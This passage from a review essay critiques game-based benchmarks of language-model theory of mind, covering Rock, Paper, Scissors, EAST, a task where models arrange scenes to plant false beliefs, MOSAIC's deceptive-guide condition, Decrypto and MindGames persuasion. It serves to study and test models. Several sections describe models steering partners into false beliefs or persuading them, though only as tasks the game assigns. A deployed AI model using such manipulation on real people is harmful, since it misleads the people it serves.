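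The strongest models of late 2025 did much better. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against each of 15 programs, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same opponents. Seven of the programs follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, and the other eight look for patterns in the player's moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and reached near-optimal play sooner against the simpler programs. One of those simpler programs tries to beat the player's last move, much like the partner that had defeated DeepSeek. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, got worse as the games went on. Neither the people nor the models did much better than chance against the program with the most complex fixed rule.

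Those results make it unlikely that language models' failure to respond to simple opponents is permanent. They don't show whether the gap between prediction and action has closed, because Wang and colleagues never asked the models for predictions. The comparison with people is also uneven, since the models had a written record of every round.

Wang and colleagues then searched automatically for short programs that would predict each player's choices. For all players, including people, the best simple programs combined a record of which moves had brought rewards with a count of the opponent's past moves. For people, the count covered only how often the opponent had made each move. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it covered which move followed which, and for GPT-5.1 it looked back two moves. Wang and colleagues suggest that the better language models keep a richer model of their opponent, and guess that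 their theory of mind has improved in general. But a table of which move follows which is close to what the tabular learner uses, and it would work equally well on an opponent with no mental states. The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, which leaves open whether the language models do anything more like reasoning about a person.

### Partners who call for different replies

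Riemer and colleagues want benchmarks to include an interactive part in which a model plays with a range of partners, and to score its predictions separately from its play. To check whether a game is suitable, they suggest measuring the average regret from using the best policy for one partner against a partner drawn at random. In Rock, Paper, Scissors with three partners that each always play the same move, the average is 1 point per round, since always playing Paper has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors. The same calculation gives 4.25 for the Battle of the Sexes and 0 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so by this measure the Prisoner's Dilemma can't show adaptation unless some of the partners react.

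They also propose word and card games such as Codenames and Hanabi, where players must work out hidden information. These games would be harder to play well with a table of past moves, but a model's losses would also be harder to explain, because the best possible play is often unknown.

Calling existing benchmarks "broken" goes too far. Riemer and colleagues concede that prediction is enough when people only want a model's insight and will make the decision themselves, and a test of prediction can be good for that purpose. It is a mistake, though, to use the test's score to decide how much freedom a model should have to act. Play with varied partners is a better guide to that, provided that the partners call for different replies. If four out of five opponents reward defection, a model can do well against most of them without noticing whom it is playing, a problem similar to having too few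 true-belief controls in a false-belief test.

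## Games that require reading or changing what another player believes

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, nothing about the game is hidden, and a table of past moves is often enough to play it well. In games where something is hidden from at least one player, good play can depend on what the other player knows. If such a game lasts only one round, there are also no earlier moves to learn from.

Hidden information also lets a designer build controls into a game. Two versions can have the same rules, characters and word lists, and differ only in a sentence or two about who knows what. If the best move differs between them, a player who ignores that information will get at least one version wrong.

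### One list of words, three states of knowledge

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built one such game, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. In EAST, two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and win only if both choose the same one. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

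| Version | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know | The other player is a surgeon | The other player is a tailor | stitches |
| One knows | The other player is a surgeon | Nothing about the other player | scalpel |
| Neither knows | Nothing about the other player | Nothing about the other player | bicycle |

Both players also know which version they are in, so in the middle version the surgeon knows that the other player has been told about the surgeon's profession.

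In the middle version, the surgeon can't guess what would suit the other player, but knows that the other player is thinking about a surgeon. The most typical surgical word is "scalpel". "Fabric" is a poor choice for the tailor because the surgeon has no reason to expect a tailor. "Stitches" suits both professions, but only the tailor can see that, because to the surgeon it is just a less typical surgical word than "scalpel". So the tailor should choose "scalpel" too, and the surgeon should expect this. In all three versions, the expected choice is the word that best fits whatever professions both players know about. If there are none, it is the word with no link to either player's profession.

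Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in ten scenarios, with each model playing with a copy of itself. Each model played every version of the scenarios with three prompts. The first asked only for the word, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked the model to think about what each player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word in almost every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other models found it in only 20% to 30% of the games where one player knew, usually because the better-informed player chose "fabric" or "stitches" or their equivalents. When neither player knew, almost every model failed with the first two prompts, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With the third prompt, most models found the word in 10% to 30% of these games.

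The version in which both players know is the weakest test because, as the researchers point out, a model can pass it by looking for a word that fits both professions, without considering what anyone knows. This shortcut fails in the other two versions.

But because each model plays with its own copy, both players could also win every game by choosing the word that comes first in the alphabet. Shuffling the list for each player doesn't prevent this. The researchers did not run a control for this rule, and their scoring only partly guards against it. They count a match on any word other than the expected one as accidental, but on the ten published lists the alphabetical rule would still find the expected word once when both players know, three times when one knows and six times when neither does. The last two results are about as good as most models' or better.

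Under the instructions the players receive, the rule wins 100% of games, so it is hard to call the expected words the only rational choices. "Bicycle" is especially doubtful. A player who knows nothing about the other might pick it as the odd one out, or might pick "stitches" because it connects "fabric" with "scalpel". Nobody has tested which of the two words people would choose.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so it may have done well partly because the answer key was based on which words it considered obvious. It also judged the models' written reasoning and found that players often assumed the other player knew things that player didn't. Each score for one version and one prompt is based on ten games, two of which use nearly the same word list.

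### Producing a belief by arranging what someone sees

In EAST, the researchers decide what each player knows. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which the model must get a character to hold a belief the researchers have chosen. The model can move people and objects around but can't say anything to anyone. Its role is like that of Anne, who moves the marble in the Sally-Anne test.

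One goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop to be in the reception, while she believes it is in the break room. The player solves this in three steps, by moving Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and then taking the laptop to the reception.

The game is built from ExploreToM's belief-tracking program. A task can combine up to three goals, all of which must hold at the end, and some goals concern what one character thinks another believes. The 600 tasks cover five settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, and 440 involve a false belief. Each task also has a question version, in which the model reads a story that reaches the same goal and must correctly answer a question about each part of that goal. Forty people each played 15 tasks in the action version by dragging pictures on a screen.

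The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. The true-belief column is calculated from the differences and variances in the paper.

| | True-belief goals | False-belief goals | False-belief goals, as questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
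| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |

The true-belief goals may not require theory of mind, although Slater and colleagues argue that they do because the player must make sure that the characters see what they need to see. The two Haiku models did as well as GPT-5 on these goals, even though they almost never produced a false belief and could rarely answer questions about one. Everyone starts in the same room, so a player who only makes the goal's factual statements true while the characters are watching will often produce the required beliefs as well. It isn't clear why the three models in the middle did worse than the Haiku models on these goals.

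The false-belief goals are a better test, and the question version is a useful control for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two larger Claude models could usually say what characters believed but failed most of the tasks that required them to bring those beliefs about. SimpleToM found a similar gap between awareness and behaviour, though acting is also harder because a step that achieves one goal can undo another.

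GPT-5 had no such gap. It passed 74 tasks by acting that it failed as questions, and passed 62 as questions that it failed by acting. It failed 28 in both forms, compared with about 21 expected if the two results were unrelated, so the questions it got wrong were almost no help in predicting which goals it would miss. The researchers suggest that being trained to act as an agent may have made GPT-5 better at tasks in that format. Another possibility is that acting let it choose the simplest route to a goal, whereas the question version made it follow someone else's.

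A player could solve the laptop task by setting up the scene that Olivia should believe in, sending her away, and then setting up the real one. This recipe works because characters in the game always believe what they last saw, go wherever the player sends them, and never guess or become suspicious. Nested beliefs need a longer recipe, but it might still only require tracking who was in the room for each step. The researchers acknowledge that models may have used shortcuts, but they did not test how many tasks a scripted player could pass with a recipe like this.

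The models' scores varied more from setting to setting than people's did, which the researchers take as evidence that the models lack a single general ability. But with 88 false-belief tasks per setting, chance alone could produce about as much variation as the four stronger models showed. When the researchers pooled all the models, though, they found that the wedding reception was harder than the government building and the hotel was easier.

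Models were better at producing true beliefs in other players than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. But people showed the same difference, and theirs was much larger than GPT-5's. The difference may arise because hiding something takes more planning than showing it, whatever the player's motives.

### Two boxes and a guide who may be lying

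*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can influence a partner with their bodies as well as their words. In its game, MOSAIC, a guide called Marie and a seeker stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. Only Marie knows which one. For ten rounds, the two characters take turns moving, rotating or standing still, and showing a facial expression. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the seeker also asks Marie a question. At the end, the game opens the box that the seeker has come closest to.

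Marie either helps the seeker or competes with them, and the researchers instruct her either to model the seeker's beliefs or not to. Each of the four combinations has an expected outcome, and the score is the share of 50 games that end that way. The last column gives the scores of PCM-LLM, the researchers' own system, which combines a hand-built module for reasoning about beliefs with a language model for conversation.

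| Marie's instructions | Expected outcome | PCM-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Help, without modelling beliefs | Seeker finds the reward | 90% |
| Help, modelling beliefs | Seeker finds the reward | 84% |
| Compete, without modelling beliefs | Seeker finds the reward, because Marie walks towards it | 92% |
| Compete, modelling beliefs | Seeker chooses the empty box | 70% |

In one of PCM-LLM's successful deceptions, Marie approached the light brown box, which held the reward, but looked displeased near it. She later said she preferred the dark brown one, and the seeker chose it.

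None of the 11 vision-language models scored significantly above 50% in any of the four conditions. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and no people played, so the results provide little evidence of how stronger models would do or how hard the game is.

Yan and colleagues examined the reasons for the scores more thoroughly than the other teams did. A seeker who always picks the same side will be right half the time, so they measured how often each model picked the same side. They also tested whether the seeker's choice depended on where the reward was. PCM-LLM's choice did in all four conditions, but only one vision-language model's did, and only in one condition. A model that received only text also did no better than chance. Replacing the pictures with blank images made one model, InternVL 8B, much better at moving towards the right box when it was helping.

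The PCM-LLM experiments did not test a simple scripted pair in which Marie stands beside the box she wants the seeker to choose and the seeker goes to that box. This pair would score 100% in all four conditions, even though the seeker would need no idea of what Marie wants or believes. PCM-LLM's scores therefore show that a system can do the task, but not that the task requires a belief module.

The scoring is odd in other ways. In the last condition, a seeker who sees through Marie's deception lowers the score, so a model that was good at both lying and detecting lies could do badly. In the third condition, a model that has been told not to model beliefs loses points if it deceives the seeker, so the score measures whether it can pretend to lack theory of mind. A seeker who stays halfway between the boxes opens neither, which counts as a failure, and this is why LLaVA 7B scored zero throughout.

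Many of the failures had little to do with beliefs. In one game, Marie meant to hint at the light brown box on her left but moved to the right. In another, she told the seeker the true location, and the seeker agreed but walked to the other box. These two examples look more like mistakes about left and right than the general problem Yan and colleagues describe, which is a gap between inferring a belief and acting on it.

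### Codes, persuasion and cards

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the board game Decrypto for language models. Alice and her teammate Bob share four secret words, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". To communicate the code 2-3-4, Alice gives the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff", from which Bob should recognise jazz, thunder and plane. Their opponent, Eve, hears the hints too. She doesn't have the words, but she has heard the hints from earlier turns, so Alice must choose hints that Bob can decode without giving the code away to Eve.

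Lupu and colleagues ran a control that the other studies lack. They wrote a program that chooses and interprets hints using word embeddings, lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur in similar contexts. The program has no representation of another player's beliefs. Two such programs playing as a team outperformed every language model in the comparison, including GPT-4o. But when the program took Bob's place in ten games with hints from people, it lost all ten. Human Bobs had won four of those games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models, won about one in six. The researchers describe the paired programs as sharing a perfect theory of mind. It seems more accurate to say that they share the same word associations, and that the program failed with people because people associate words differently.

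The version of Llama 3.1 8B that Sclar and colleagues trained on ExploreToM stories did no better than the original model as either Bob or Eve. This is another sign that the training does not carry over to tasks that look very different.

In a separate test, Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Most models predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, although she did so only about half the time. Lupu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to see the game from Eve's side. But if Eve is right half the time, the correct code is by far her most likely guess, so always predicting it is more accurate than trying to pick her mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B, the one model that avoided the pattern, was less accurate. The models' explanations are better evidence of the failure, because they gave reasons for Eve to succeed even on the first turn, when she has nothing to base a guess on.

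In MindGames, a game from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind* (2025), a persuader must get a target to choose proposal A from three policy proposals. The target starts out preferring C because it is missing some of the facts. Two of those facts would lead it to choose A, but if it learns all of them it will choose B. The persuader therefore has to know which facts the target is missing and what it cares about. One version of the game shows the persuader this information, while the other requires the persuader to ask for it.

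In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model o3 play the game. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and responded only to facts. The last row shows the results with human targets.

| Target | o3, told | o3, has to ask | People, told | People, have to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
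| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person | no better than when it had to ask | 51% | 35% | 34% |

Moore and colleagues calculated that a persuader who reveals facts at random would succeed against the program about 7.5% of the time, and o3 did no better than that when it had to ask. On average, o3 revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. The researchers conclude that o3 can use information about someone's mind when it has it, but has trouble planning how to get it. They add that weak planning in general or a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner could also explain the result. It is also puzzling that people did no better when they were shown the answers, though they may have found the table of policies hard to use.

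*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) uses a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only a few short hints. It scores both how well the game goes and whether a model can work out why a partner gave a particular hint. The other games don't require a model to explain the reason behind a move. *EnactToM* (2026), presented as an evolving benchmark, tests functional theory of mind in agents that act in a simulated physical setting. A changing set of tasks would be harder to learn from published examples than a fixed list like EAST's.

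### What a score in a game includes

Games give a model more ways to fail than a Sally-Anne question does. A player has to understand the rules, plan several steps and produce a legal move, and a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong. Lupu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing a game that requires only associations between words. Comparing a model's scores on two versions of the same game is usually more informative than either score alone. In MindGames, the rules and payoffs are the same whether or not the model is shown the target's mental states, so misunderstanding the rules or payoffs can't explain o3's fall from 65% to 6%.

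Results depend just as much on the partner. In the games in which it had to ask, o3 succeeded 6% of the time with the program as its target and 51% of the time with people, who may have volunteered information or responded to rhetoric that the program ignored. However, Moore and colleagues had to discard 182 of 413 games with human targets because, before the persuader wrote anything, the target had not chosen the policy that best fitted their assigned values. Pairing a model with a copy of itself avoids this problem but rewards habits that the two share. The word-embedding program in Decrypto shows how large that effect can be, and EAST has so far used only identical pairs.

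Results from different games are also hard to compare because the studies use different measures and mostly different models. One study counts matching words, another completed goals, and another the turns a team survives. Of the models tested in EAST, Slater's game, MOSAIC, Decrypto and the 2026 MindGames study, only Llama 3.1 8B was tested in more than one.

Using several games helps because their shortcuts differ. Alphabetical order wins at EAST but doesn't help a model hide a laptop from Olivia. The recipe for Olivia doesn't reveal what a stranger knows about three policies, and a shared dictionary is useless against someone who must be misled. In a broad written suite such as ToMBench, the subject varies but the model always picks an answer, whereas in these games it must sometimes match another player's choice, hide a fact or ask for one. If a model did well in all of them with partners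 it had not met before, no single shortcut of this kind could explain its success.

General planning skill could still explain success in Slater's game, but the game would be easy to adapt to test this. A camera that keeps only its latest picture of each object could replace Olivia, and the player would have to leave it with a picture of the laptop in the break room. The moves would be almost the same. A model that passed with Olivia and failed with the camera would have some ability specific to minds. Equal scores would suggest that the model plans around people much as it plans around any record that can go out of date.

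Testing a model on several games can also help locate a weakness. If GPT-5 could arrange what Olivia sees but failed to ask the right questions in MindGames, its problem would probably be finding out about other minds rather than using what it knows. At present, that comparison would have to use GPT-5's results from one study and o3's from another.
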